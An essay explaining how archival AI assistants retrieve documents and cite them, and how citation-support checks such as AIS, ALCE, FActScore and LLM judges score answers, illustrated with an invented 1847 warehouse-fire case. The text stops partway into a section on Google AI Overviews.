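# What counts as a source supporting a claim when machines write from archives

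## How machines write from archives and what a citation promises

An archival assistant is a program that takes a question in ordinary language, searches an archive's digitised documents and returns a short written answer with references. The European Parliament and the National Library of Luxembourg offer such assistants to the public, and other archives are testing them. The answers consist of claims, which are statements that can be true or false and are usually one sentence long in these answers. A document is a particular record, such as a letter, a register or a newspaper report, in its surviving form. It becomes a source when someone uses it as evidence for a claim.

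A reference beside a sentence implies that the document supports the sentence. Developers of language technology usually test this with an entailment check, an automatic test of whether a reader who accepts the cited text would conclude that the sentence is true. A sentence can pass this test even if the cited document is forged. Historians also ask whether the document is genuine, whether its author is credible, whether two documents that agree were copied from the same report, and what is missing from the record.

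### From the page to the answer

The assistants share a design called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection and a language model writes an answer from the passages found. A language model working alone writes from what it learned in training and has no document to cite. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) explain in *HistoRAG* that retrieval-augmented generation keeps the archive separate from the model so that a reader can trace a statement back to an identifiable text.

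Before anyone asks a question, staff scan the documents, and text-recognition software turns the images into searchable text. Either step can lose or alter part of a document. Recognition is routine for print but much harder for handwriting. *National Library of Luxembourg publishes manuscript transcribed with AI technology*, a notice from CENL, the association of European national libraries, describes the first manuscript that the Luxembourg library converted with text-recognition software.

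The system then cuts the text into passages. In *chat.eluxemburgensia.lu*, Maurer (2023), who heads the Luxembourg library's IT department, describes how the library divided its newspapers into articles, discarded those under 100 characters and made 9.5 million passages from 8 million articles. Each passage carries the newspaper's name, the date and a web address. Delepine (2025), in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*, reports that the European Parliament's archives cut each document into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and store the document's type, reference number, title and year with them. These labels make a citation possible later. Neither Maurer nor Delepine mentions a label showing whether a text is an original or a late copy, or how its writer learned what it reports.

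To search by meaning as well as by exact words, the system converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The Parliament's lists have 1,024 numbers and Luxembourg's have 1,536. The system also converts the question and compares it with the stored passages, typically by cosine similarity. For two lists u and v this is u·v / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. The score reflects how close the question and passage are in subject and wording, not whether the passage is true.

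Embeddings also reflect the language of a passage. Maurer's team took 5,000 German and 5,000 French passages on the same topic and found that their embeddings formed separate clusters, so a search in French would tend to return more articles from French newspapers. The library used translation to fix this, and the chatbot now looks for articles in both German and French, whatever language the user writes in.

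At the launch of Archibot, the Parliament's assistant, Euronews (2024) reported that it was built on Anthropic's Claude model. According to Delepine, Archibot selects documents by running a keyword search on the names in the question, which returns 10 results, and an embedding search, which returns 20. It merges the 30 results, scores them again for relevance and keeps at most eight, each of which must score more than 0.4 times the highest score. If the best document scores 0.9, Archibot drops everything at or below 0.36. Because the threshold is relative to the highest score, the best document always passes, even when nothing in the archive answers the question well.

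The chosen passages go into a prompt, the text that the language model receives as its instructions. Luxembourg's prompt begins with an instruction, in German, to use only the information in the newspaper articles that follow. The articles come next, each under its date, and then the user's question, which in Maurer's example is when workers built the Grand Duchess Charlotte Bridge. A model may fail to follow the instruction. Delepine writes that grounding answers in archival sources avoids hallucination, meaning fluent statements with no basis. The library's help page, eluxemburgensia.lu's *F.A.Q*, is more cautious and warns that the chatbot may not identify the relevant information even if the articles address the question correctly. This caution seems right. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann cite a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, who found that commercial legal research tools of this design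 hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the design alone does not prevent hallucination.

The citation comes last. The Luxembourg chatbot lists the articles it used under each reply. *History's New Chatty Companion* (C2DH, 2024), an account of a workshop in which historians in Luxembourg tried the tool, puts the number at about a dozen. Because the list covers the whole reply, a reader who doubts one sentence has to work out which article bears on it and, since the system splits long articles, which part. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of "instant history"* (Finn and Khosrowi, 2026) describes answers that attach references to individual points, which shortens the search.

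The US National Archives (NARA) has moved more slowly. 404 Media's *‘AI-Mazing Tech-Venture’* reported that staff saw a demonstration of Google's Gemini in June 2024 and that the agency planned to open a public chatbot, "Archie AI", in December. That month, Reilly (2024), the agency's digital engagement director, presented an experiment with the same features: natural-language questions, search by meaning, a machine-written summary, and citations linking to the digitised documents. In an inventory updated in February 2026, NARA still listed the search as a pilot and a chat interface to archival documents as a plan.

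Sweden's national archives, Riksarkivet, took another approach in September 2026. Its *Test our new AI integration* describes a connection that lets general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude search the collections directly and read millions of handwritten documents that software has transcribed. The assistant a researcher already uses can then do both the searching and the writing. Riksarkivet warns testers that assistants can misunderstand and misquote.

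### Finding documents and interpreting them

Finn and Khosrowi's argument is about the uses these tools encourage. An assistant can help someone find documents, for example by bringing together records on one theme that share no keyword, which Finn and Khosrowi value. It can also interpret documents by telling the user what happened and why. The interfaces Finn and Khosrowi examined don't separate these two uses. Archibot's page told users to type a search and, a line later, to enter a question. One suggested question was "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" In the American demonstration, somebody asked how Kennedy's assassination affected the Cold War.

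No record in an archive contains the answer to that last question. Somebody has to choose among records, weigh them and argue for a connection. With an assistant, the user sees a paragraph and some references. The Archives of the European Parliament invite visitors to "chat directly with the Archive's documents". Finn and Khosrowi object to such wording because it hides everyone between the event and the answer, including the clerks who made the record, the archivists who kept it and the people who decided what to scan. The model adds another layer of interpretation.

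Finn and Khosrowi grant that none of this is new, since people misread sources long before chatbots and keyword search steers researchers too. They argue that the assistants make an old mistake worse because they are more opaque and error-prone than the experts whose role they partly take over, and because an easy conversation makes the missing expertise harder to notice. Their evidence on how readers behave is thin. It consists largely of general studies of chatbot use and online comments, including one under the announcement of Archibot that welcomed history that is "not filtered, not opinionated". Luxembourg's figures do not help much, because users left 96 per cent of replies unrated and split the rest evenly between thumbs up and thumbs down. The point about the interfaces is stronger, because anyone can read the questions they prompt users to ask.

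Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann find the same confusion in standard systems, which use one sentence from the user as both the search request and the question for the model. A historian of automation, for example, needs to search broadly for West German press coverage of computers and unemployment, then ask a specific question about how opinion shifted. The researchers built a system that separates the two steps and makes the user deliberately transfer documents from the search to the question.

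Their tests used 102,189 articles published in the magazine *Der Spiegel* between 1950 and 1979, and revealed retrieval problems that a seamless pipeline can hide. A search using 1970s vocabulary returned no passages from the 1950s. Similarity scores agreed only weakly with relevance ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.275, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A language model supplied those ratings, so the correlation does not directly show how well the scores would match a historian's judgment.

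Errors in finding sources carry over into the writing. When the historians in the Luxembourg workshop asked about Gustave Simon, the chatbot gave answers about two men of that name, the Nazi governor of occupied Luxembourg and a singer who taught at the conservatoire. A historian would work out which man each article was about before writing.

That sorting belongs to a stage that manuals of historical method place between finding documents and interpreting them. Langlois and Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1906) starts with the search for documents. Next comes source criticism, in which historians examine a document's origin, transmission, meaning and credibility before using it as evidence. Only then do they combine the results into an account. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann trace the distinction between finding and interpretation to the German historian Johann Gustav Droysen,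 who formalised it in 1857. The French medievalist Marc Bloch objected in *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien* that no historian has ever worked in so neat a sequence, because nobody can search for documents, or even read one profitably, without already having a question. He was surely right about the sequence, but each task still has to be done, and the systems that Delepine and Maurer describe have no step for criticism. After Archibot's second scoring ranks documents by relevance, the model starts writing.

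### What a footnote is for

According to Grafton (1994), in *The Footnote from De Thou to Ranke*, manuals give historians two tasks, to examine all the sources relevant to a problem and to build a new narrative or argument from them. The footnote is supposed to prove that the historian has done both. Readers can also use it to find the document and check whether it supports the claim. Grafton associates this idea with the French scholar Pierre Bayle and his time, when historians were working out how to produce "a page that the reader can check" (*Tiny outward and visible signs of the scholar's inward game*, Times Higher Education).

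A writer can use a footnote to show how far he trusts a source as well as to name it. In his history of the Roman Empire, Edward Gibbon calls one Sosius Falco "a rash youth". His footnote gives the story behind this and opens with "If we credit Capitolinus (which is rather difficult)". Bloch wanted this sort of candour on a larger scale. He thought a list of archive references at the front of a book was good but insufficient, and asked that every serious history include a chapter, or several paragraphs, on how its author could know what he was about to say.

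Grafton warns against expecting too much of notes. No historian can cite every relevant source, and the next person to go through the same boxes would probably arrange the material differently. He thinks notes serve to persuade readers that the historian has done an acceptable amount of work, but do not prove that each statement rests on an unassailable mass of facts. He compares them to the diplomas on a doctor's wall, which show that the doctor is competent but do not guarantee that any particular operation will succeed.

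A historian's footnote is valuable partly because of the person who wrote it. The reader assumes that this person has read the document, compared it with others and decided to rely on it. An archival assistant's citation looks much the same, and its link can take the reader to the document faster. But a search score and a language model produced the citation, and it's possible that nobody has decided to rely on the document, so the reader has to make that decision.

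### A warehouse fire

An invented case makes the difficulty easier to see. A port warehouse burned on 12 March 1847, and four documents survive:

- (a) A letter of 14 March in which the harbour master wrote that the fire began in the tar store and that no lives were lost. It survives only in a copy of 1890.
- (b) A report in the *Gazette*, which gives the tar store as the origin on the harbour master's word.
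- (c) A report in the *Courier*, which reprints the *Gazette* without naming it.
- (d) A burial register with entries for three warehouse labourers, buried on 14 and 15 March, "killed by accident at the quay".

Someone asks an archival assistant about the fire. The system finds all four documents, and the machine writes:

> The fire began in the tar store [letter]. Three contemporary documents report this origin [letter, Gazette, Courier]. Three labourers died in the fire [register]. No newspaper blamed the owners [Gazette, Courier].

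All four documents exist, and each reference leads to the document it names. A reader could open them all in a few minutes. Does each citation support its sentence?

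## How automatic checks decide that a source supports a claim

Many automatic checks of citations follow a definition of support that a team at Google Research wrote for human raters. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, designed one test for chatbot replies, news summaries and descriptions of tables, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Roughly, a claim is attributable when an ordinary reader would accept "according to this source, the claim". The details of the exact definition matter for historical writing.

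### The "according to" test

The definition begins with the standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was said. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" qualifies. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" also qualifies, because the reader needs only the date it was said. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because "he" could be anyone, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't because the reader can't tell what time it refers to.

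A standalone proposition, interpreted relative to a given time, is attributable to the parts of a document collection that a system cites if and only if a generic hearer would affirm, at a chosen level of confidence, "According to the cited text, [proposition]". It meets the AIS standard if it is attributable in this sense and the system supplied the cited text along with the sentence. The generic hearer is an idealised reader with no special knowledge of the writer. The definition doesn't fix the level of confidence, so whoever applies the test has to choose it.

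Most sentences in an answer depend on the sentences around them for their meaning. Rashkin and colleagues therefore use the explicature, a paraphrase that keeps a sentence's meaning in context but can be understood on its own. Suppose a user asks about Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The rater compares the source with the explicature, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The full test is whether the generic hearer would affirm "According to P, E(c, s)", where E(c, s) is the explicature of sentence s in context c. A reply whose meaning is unclear even in context, such as "the band was The Beatles" in answer to the question about Harrison's age, has no explicature and fails. The definition also excludes questions, because they make no claim that a source could support.

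In the answer about the warehouse fire, the sentence "Three contemporary documents report this origin" depends on context in this way. Its explicature is roughly "Three documents from the time report that the warehouse fire of 12 March 1847 began in the tar store".

Sources seldom state a claim in the same words, so the reader needs some background knowledge. The passage that supports the claim about Harrison's age gives only his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The reader has to calculate his age and recognise that "his debut solo album" means Harrison's. Another example adds running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy, and must assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions, which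 the passage specifies only for *The Fellowship of the Ring*.

Rashkin and colleagues present both as hard cases and told their raters to apply the test strictly, without assuming anything beyond what the text conveys. In one training example, a document states that the New York subway opened in 1904, and a reply that puts the opening in "late 1904" fails because of the word "late". Yet the Harrison example passes, even though it requires arithmetic and some common sense about names. The instruction to be strict reduces how much background knowledge raters may use but leaves the limit unclear.

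Real raters also differ in what they know. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) had speakers of several languages apply the AIS test. When asked how many countries there are in the United States, the system answered 50 and cited a passage describing a country composed of 50 states. English-speaking raters accepted the citation, but Telugu-speaking raters, who saw a translation, did not. Muller and colleagues suspect that people familiar with the United States read the question more loosely. People who use an archive probably differ at least as much, since some know the period well and others are new to it.

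Rashkin and colleagues exclude source quality from the scope of AIS and instruct raters to ignore whether the document is correct or trustworthy, because a separate task will cover that. They assume that the source is a reference and that a working system may select its sources for trustworthiness. They describe verification against a known source as "necessary but not sufficient" for good generated text. A claim copied from a forged letter can therefore pass without violating the standard. This is a problem for systems like the Parliament's and Luxembourg's assistants, whose published descriptions include no separate task for judging whether sources are correct or trustworthy.

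### Natural language inference

Rating by hand is slow. Even after practice, raters needed on average 73 seconds for a reply in a conversation and more than four minutes for a news summary, and each item went to five raters. Developers therefore automated the judgment with classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The classifier assigns one of three labels. With the harbour master's letter as the premise, they work like this:

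| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fire began in the tar store. | Entailment | The letter gives this origin. |
| Three labourers died in the fire. | Contradiction | The letter reports that no lives were lost. |
| The owners had insured the warehouse. | Neutral | The letter leaves the matter open. |

To train a classifier, developers collect many thousands of pairs of texts that people have already labelled. The classifier takes in a pair and produces a probability for each label. If it gives the human label a probability of p, the penalty is −log p (natural logarithm), which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. The training procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. The trained classifier is given no rules of logic and predicts what the people who labelled the data would probably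 have decided.

One widely used classifier, TRUE, came out of work by Honovich and colleagues in 2022. It has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its developers trained it on six datasets drawn from image captions, Wikipedia and school science questions, among other material. None of the six consists of archival records. TRUE gives a 1 if the source entails the claim and a 0 otherwise, so it doesn't distinguish a source that contradicts the claim from one that is unrelated to it.

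The meaning of the labels depends on how the labellers understood entailment. In logic, a text entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible case in which the text is true. Very little in ordinary prose meets that standard. Ido Dagan and colleagues organised an early competition on the task in 2005 and used a looser working definition, in which a text entails a claim if a person reading the text would typically infer that the claim is most likely true. That definition relies on common background knowledge and a shared understanding of language.

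Some linguists thought the definition mixed too many kinds of inference together. In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) distinguished several of them. Suppose a report states that a clerk managed to save some of the ledgers. It follows strictly that the clerk saved some ledgers. The word "managed" also suggests that this was difficult, which linguists call a conventional implicature because the suggestion comes with the word. A reader will probably also gather that other ledgers burned, assuming that a cooperative writer would have written "all" if that were true. Linguists call this a conversational implicature. Anybody who knows what ledgers were for will also infer, from knowledge of the world, that the warehouse kept accounts. Zaenen and colleagues considered world knowledge the least well defined of these categories. They found competition examples that fitted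 none of the categories, and wanted test sets tied more closely to identifiable patterns of inference.

Christopher Manning, a computer scientist and linguist at Stanford, argued that systems should go beyond strict entailment, because people who want to search and question documents would have little use for a system that stopped there. In *Robust Textual Inference*, an April talk, Manning (2006) described the goal as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that requires. His written reply to Zaenen and colleagues that year gives the example of a text saying that Jorma Ollila joined Nokia in 1985 and took the helm in 1992. A useful system should conclude that Ollila has served as Nokia's chief executive, though no rule of grammar leads from "the helm" to that job.

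Developers have mostly followed Manning, and the large training sets use the judgments of ordinary readers. This seems reasonable for everyday text, but the objection to it is stronger for archives. A single label of "entailment" doesn't show whether the claim follows from the words of a document or from something the reader assumed about the world, and modern readers' assumptions about a port in 1847 may be wrong.

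### Citation recall and precision

A classifier judges one pair of texts at a time. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) combined such judgments into a score for a whole answer in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 1,000 questions from each of three collections. A system must answer from 100-word passages taken from Wikipedia or the wider web, and may cite up to three for each sentence.

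Let s_i be a sentence in the answer and C_i the set of passages it cites. Let φ(premise, hypothesis) equal 1 if the classifier finds entailment and 0 if it doesn't. The two measures are:

- **Citation recall.** A sentence scores 1 if C_i is not empty and φ(C_i, s_i) = 1, with all the passages in C_i joined into one text. Otherwise it scores 0. The recall of the answer is the average over its sentences.
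- **Citation precision.** A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s_i) = 0 and φ(C_i without c, s_i) = 1. In other words, c does not entail the sentence alone and the other citations entail it without c. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0. The precision of the answer is the average over all its citations.

Joining the passages lets several documents together support a sentence that none of them supports alone. For example, one passage could give Harrison's birth date and another the album's release date.

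The precision rule allows redundant citations. Gao and colleagues chose not to require the smallest possible set because human writers often cite extra sources to make a statement more credible. If the archival assistant had cited both the *Gazette* and the *Courier* for the fire's origin, both citations would have earned full marks, since each report gives the tar store as the origin. The *Courier* reprinted the *Gazette*'s report, but that would not have affected the score.

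The same rule can be too harsh on a source that supports part of a sentence, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the sentence "The fire began in the tar store and killed nobody" cites both the letter and the *Gazette*. The *Gazette* report covers only where the fire began, so it does not entail the whole sentence, while the letter does so on its own. The rule therefore classes the *Gazette* as irrelevant, though most readers would call it partial support.

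Later papers often combine the two measures, precision (P) and recall (R), into one number. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) uses their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Systems with nearly the same F1 can differ considerably in precision and recall, as results in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which still relies on ALCE, show. The model Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with its own citations and reached a recall of 61.4 per cent and a precision of 58.1. When a small add-on to another model supplied the citations for the same answers, recall fell to 54.8 and precision rose to 65.9. The F1 scores were 59.7 and 59.8. A reader would notice the difference, because the add-on leaves more sentences without full support but cites fewer useless passages.

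Neither measure tests whether an answer is good. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the top search result word for word and cited it, and it scored 99.4 per cent on both. ALCE detects such answers with separate scores for fluency and correctness. The correctness score compares an answer with reference answers from existing datasets, but archives rarely have reference answers for the questions their users ask.

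Developers can also use the check to choose which answer readers see. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On one collection, this raised average citation recall from 73.6 to 84.8 per cent, while correctness hardly changed.

### Smaller claims and more labels

A sentence often contains more than one claim. If the archival assistant had written "The fire began in the tar store and killed three labourers" and cited the letter, the whole sentence would fail, although the letter supports half of it. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by splitting a text into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each. A classifier or a person then checks each statement, and the score is the share that are supported. The sentence about the fire would score 1/2,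 and the reader would know which half lacked support. AutoAIS, also from 2023, checks whole sentences and reports the share that their citations support. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) uses both.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also change its meaning. "The harbour master wrote that no lives were lost" is a claim about a letter. If a program shortens it to "No lives were lost", it becomes a claim about the fire, and a checker will accept the letter as support for either version. The loss is serious because historians use phrases like "the harbour master wrote" to show how far they commit themselves. For a related reason, Rashkin and colleagues asked raters to judge news summaries whole. Two statements can each be faithful to an article and still mislead when a summary puts them together, for example in the wrong order.

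In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), Yue and colleagues proposed AttrScore, which sorts citations into three categories. A citation is attributable if the reference fully supports the statement, extrapolatory if the reference lacks the information needed to decide, and contradictory if it conflicts with the statement. A citation to the register for "Three labourers died in the fire" would probably be extrapolatory, because the register does not mention a fire. A citation to the letter would be contradictory. ALCE gives both a zero, although the first problem requires finding another document and the second requires deciding which document to believe.

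### Language models as judges

AttrScore is also part of a shift from classifiers trained only for inference to general language models. A developer can give such a model the cited text, the claim and a description of the labels, and have it choose a label. Developers can change the standard by rewriting the instructions. But the model can use only what is in the prompt and what it learned in training. If the prompt doesn't mention that the harbour master's letter survives in a copy of 1890, the model cannot take that into account.

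Early results were mixed. In 2023 Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT was poor at identifying partial support. The same year, Muller and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 on only 250 labelled examples, and it outperformed inference classifiers trained on millions. Direct testing is needed to show how closely any of these methods agrees with human judgment.

The older methods remained in use. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, analysed 134 papers from a literature search in February 2025. Inference classifiers were still the most common way to decide whether a source supports a text, while language-model judges were increasingly used to assess whether long answers are correct. The paper counted 300 evaluation metrics but only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used, ALCE and G-Eval. In G-Eval, a language model grades qualities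 such as fluency and relevance.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) also use language models to find the support. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, a model receives a question, an answer and a set of sentences, and selects the sentences that support the answer. They compared prompting a single model, taking a majority vote among three models, and training a small model for the task. To make the training data, they gave a large model chosen Wikipedia sentences and had it write questions and answers that those sentences were meant to support. They then added similar articles as distractors. On questions that require combining facts from different articles, the small model reached an F1 score of 78.2, against 52.5 for a prompted model 70 times its size.

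A smaller model trained on data of this kind learns its standard of support from a language model, and no person needs to have judged each example. The relevance ratings in Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's 2026 tests also came from a language model, though relevance is easier to judge than support. CiteEval, another framework from 2025, considers more than the entailment check does and rates citations in light of the question and everything the system retrieved.

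### Scoring the warehouse answer

The answer about the warehouse fire has four sentences and seven citations. Suppose an entailment check produces the following results:

| Sentence | Cited documents | Entailed? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire began in the tar store. | letter | yes | 1 of 1 |
| Three contemporary documents report this origin. | letter, *Gazette*, *Courier* | yes | 3 of 3 |
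| Three labourers died in the fire. | register | no | 0 of 1 |
| No newspaper blamed the owners. | *Gazette*, *Courier* | no | 0 of 2 |

The opening sentence passes because the letter directly states the origin. The claim about three documents passes once the program combines the three texts. All three citations count, because removing any one would leave only two documents. The register records deaths by accident at the quay and does not mention a fire. The two newspaper reports are not enough to establish what every newspaper printed.

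Two of the four sentences pass, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50 per cent. Four of the seven citations count, so citation precision is 4/7, or about 57 per cent. F1 is 8/15, or about 53 per cent. ChatGPT scored similarly in 2023 on ALCE's hardest explanatory questions, with 51.1 per cent recall and 50.0 per cent precision.

The letter's report that no lives were lost does not affect the verdict about the labourers, because the sentence about them cites only the register and the classifier receives only the cited source.

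These scores depend entirely on the four verdicts, some of which a historian might dispute. A historian who concluded from the dates and the place of death that the labourers did die in the fire would raise recall to 3/4 and precision to 5/7. One who refused to count an 1890 copy and a reprinted report as contemporary documents would instead lower the original scores to 1/4 for recall and 1/7 for precision.

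## How well the automatic checks match human judgement

The scores for the warehouse answer were calculated as if all four verdicts were correct. A real checker is meant to decide as human raters would, but it gets some verdicts wrong by that standard. Whether the standard suits a historian is a separate question, which matters less if checkers often fail to meet it.

### Comparing checkers with raters

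Measuring agreement requires claims, the texts they cite and human verdicts on each pair. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) assembled such a collection from seven existing datasets. It reduced the labels to "attributable" and "not attributable" and took equal numbers of each, so a checker that guessed would be right half the time.

The inference classifier TRUE disagreed with the raters on about 15 per cent of the items from AttributedQA, a dataset of short answers. On ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists in many fields, it disagreed on 45 per cent, which is close to guessing. Extra training helped, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 still reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 score across the two labels) of only around 80 per cent after training on some 13,000 of the examples.

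Li and colleagues then read more than 300 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In about two thirds, the model had overlooked a detail, such as a number, or had failed to draw an inference that people draw easily. Another 26.8 per cent arose because the raters had seen a whole web page, while the model received only the extract that a rater had copied from it. It's not obvious that the model was wrong in those cases, since it and the raters were judging different evidence.

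### Eight scorers compared

The models in that test are now old. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) asked a more practical question: does a checker that works well on one dataset work well on the next? They compared eight scorers, each of which gives a claim and a text a number instead of a verdict:

- Word overlap divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number that appear in either.
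- MiniLM and MPNet are embedding models. A fourth scorer blends MiniLM with word overlap.
- BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, taking context into account.
- Two inference classifiers differ in their training data. One learned from MNLI, a general collection of labelled sentence pairs, and the other from data that included FEVER, a fact-checking collection.
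- MiniCheck is a model that its developers built to check claims against documents.

Ding and colleagues tested scorers on three abilities that developers often treat as one. The first is ranking the passage an answer came from, or one that people marked as relevant, above other passages. The second is predicting whether raters will say that a cited text supports a sentence in a machine-written answer, and the third is predicting whether they will say that a text supports a short factual claim.

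For the second and third, they used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the scorer gives a higher score to a randomly chosen claim that raters judged supported than to a randomly chosen claim that they judged unsupported, with a tie counting as half. If two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unsupported claims score 0.6 and 0.2, the supported claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A perfect scorer gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on where the developer sets the line between pass and fail, so a scorer with a high AUROC can still give poor verdicts if the line is in the wrong place.

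The table gives the results. The first four datasets come from AttributionBench and contain 1,610 human verdicts in total. HAGRID adds 2,150 verdicts on machine-written answers, and VitaminC adds 4,000 on short factual claims.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
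| MiniLM | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MPNet | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Blend | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| MNLI classifier | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FEVER classifier | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The MNLI classifier scored best on the short answers in AttributedQA. On the long explanatory answers in LFQA, it did barely better than chance, while BERTScore's result rose from 0.69 on AttributedQA to 0.91. A developer who chose the classifier for its results on short answers would have had an almost useless check on long ones.

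Ding and colleagues caution that this collapse occurred in one classifier and doesn't show that entailment checks fail in general. On the same answers, the FEVER classifier scored 0.72 and MiniCheck scored 0.85, which is close enough to BERTScore's result that the difference may be due to chance. The cause of the collapse is unknown. Long answers alone don't explain it, because HAGRID's answers are also long and the MNLI classifier came first there. Long sources are a more plausible explanation, since the cited texts average 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA, and HAGRID's are short quotations. But doubling the amount of text the MNLI classifier could read made no difference, and when the sources were of similar length, it still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA.

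Every scorer did badly on ExpertQA, and three further models that Ding and colleagues tried on it scored no higher than 0.60. They describe the dataset as underspecified, so the low scores may be partly due to the items or the human labels rather than the scorers. The ExpertQA results are still the most worrying for an archive, since a historian's question is usually closer to a specialist's than to a quiz question. All the datasets with human verdicts on support are in English, and none consists of archival records.

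Choosing the scorer with the best average does not reliably give the best one for a new collection. Ding and colleagues picked the best scorer on three of the AttributionBench datasets and applied it to the fourth, where on average it fell 0.172 short of that dataset's best scorer. Using MiniCheck on every dataset reduced the shortfall to 0.044, but they could identify it as the safest choice only because they had human verdicts for all four. They advise having people label a sample from the collection in question and choosing the scorer on that basis. For an archive, this would mean paying people to judge claims against its own letters and registers.

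A good search score is no substitute for a check, because a passage can be on exactly the right subject and still not support the sentence. In one test, Ding and colleagues mixed the passages behind an answer with misleading ones that shared many of the answer's words. The embedding model ranked a correct passage first 93 per cent of the time, while an inference classifier did so only 59 per cent of the time. On VitaminC, where short claims often differ from the source in one decisive detail, the embedding models did worse, scoring about 0.61 against 0.89 for the FEVER classifier.

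Ding and colleagues also prompted a large language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to rate support from 0 to 1. It scored 0.92 on AttributedQA, 0.88 on LFQA, 0.79 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.73 on ExpertQA. Its score did not collapse on any dataset, and it did clearly better than the other scorers on expert questions, though it was not the best on every dataset. It also cost about 100 times as much, and its ratings can vary between runs. The comparison is not quite even, because the model rated a smaller sample and returned no usable score for 72 of 480 items. When the researchers counted those as 0.5, its results fell slightly but stayed well above chance. The extra cost may be worth paying to check a contested sentence in a historical answer.

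### What raters' agreement can establish

All these results treat the raters' verdict as correct. Researchers usually defend this by showing that raters agree with one another, and they often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90 per cent of items and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, κ is 0.8.

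Agreement between models does not show that their verdicts are right. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label 160 items separately. The models agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.83) but much less with the human raters (κ of about 0.47). On Stanford-GenSearch, the models agreed with each other even more closely and still diverged from people. The models may have interpreted the task in the same way, but differently from the raters.

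Human raters can share a blind spot too, particularly when they see only a passage and a sentence. Suppose ten raters receive the texts of the harbour master's letter, the *Gazette* report and the *Courier* report, together with the sentence "Three contemporary documents report this origin". All ten would probably accept it. Their agreement would show that the wording is clear and that ordinary readers take the texts to report the same origin. But the raters would have no evidence about whether the letter is a faithful copy or whether the *Courier* had any information of its own, so their agreement could not establish either point. A checker that matched all ten would score perfectly, even though it had accepted a sentence that a historian would reject.

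The AttributionBench errors are harder to explain this way, since some of those raters saw the whole page. More context can help raters only if it includes the relevant facts, such as the archive's description of the letter.

### What the checks find in working systems

Despite these limits, the checks can measure how often deployed systems cite sources that don't support their claims. The largest recent test concerns AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries Google places above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 summaries. A language model split the summaries into 98,020 short claims and compared each with all the cited pages the researchers could collect.

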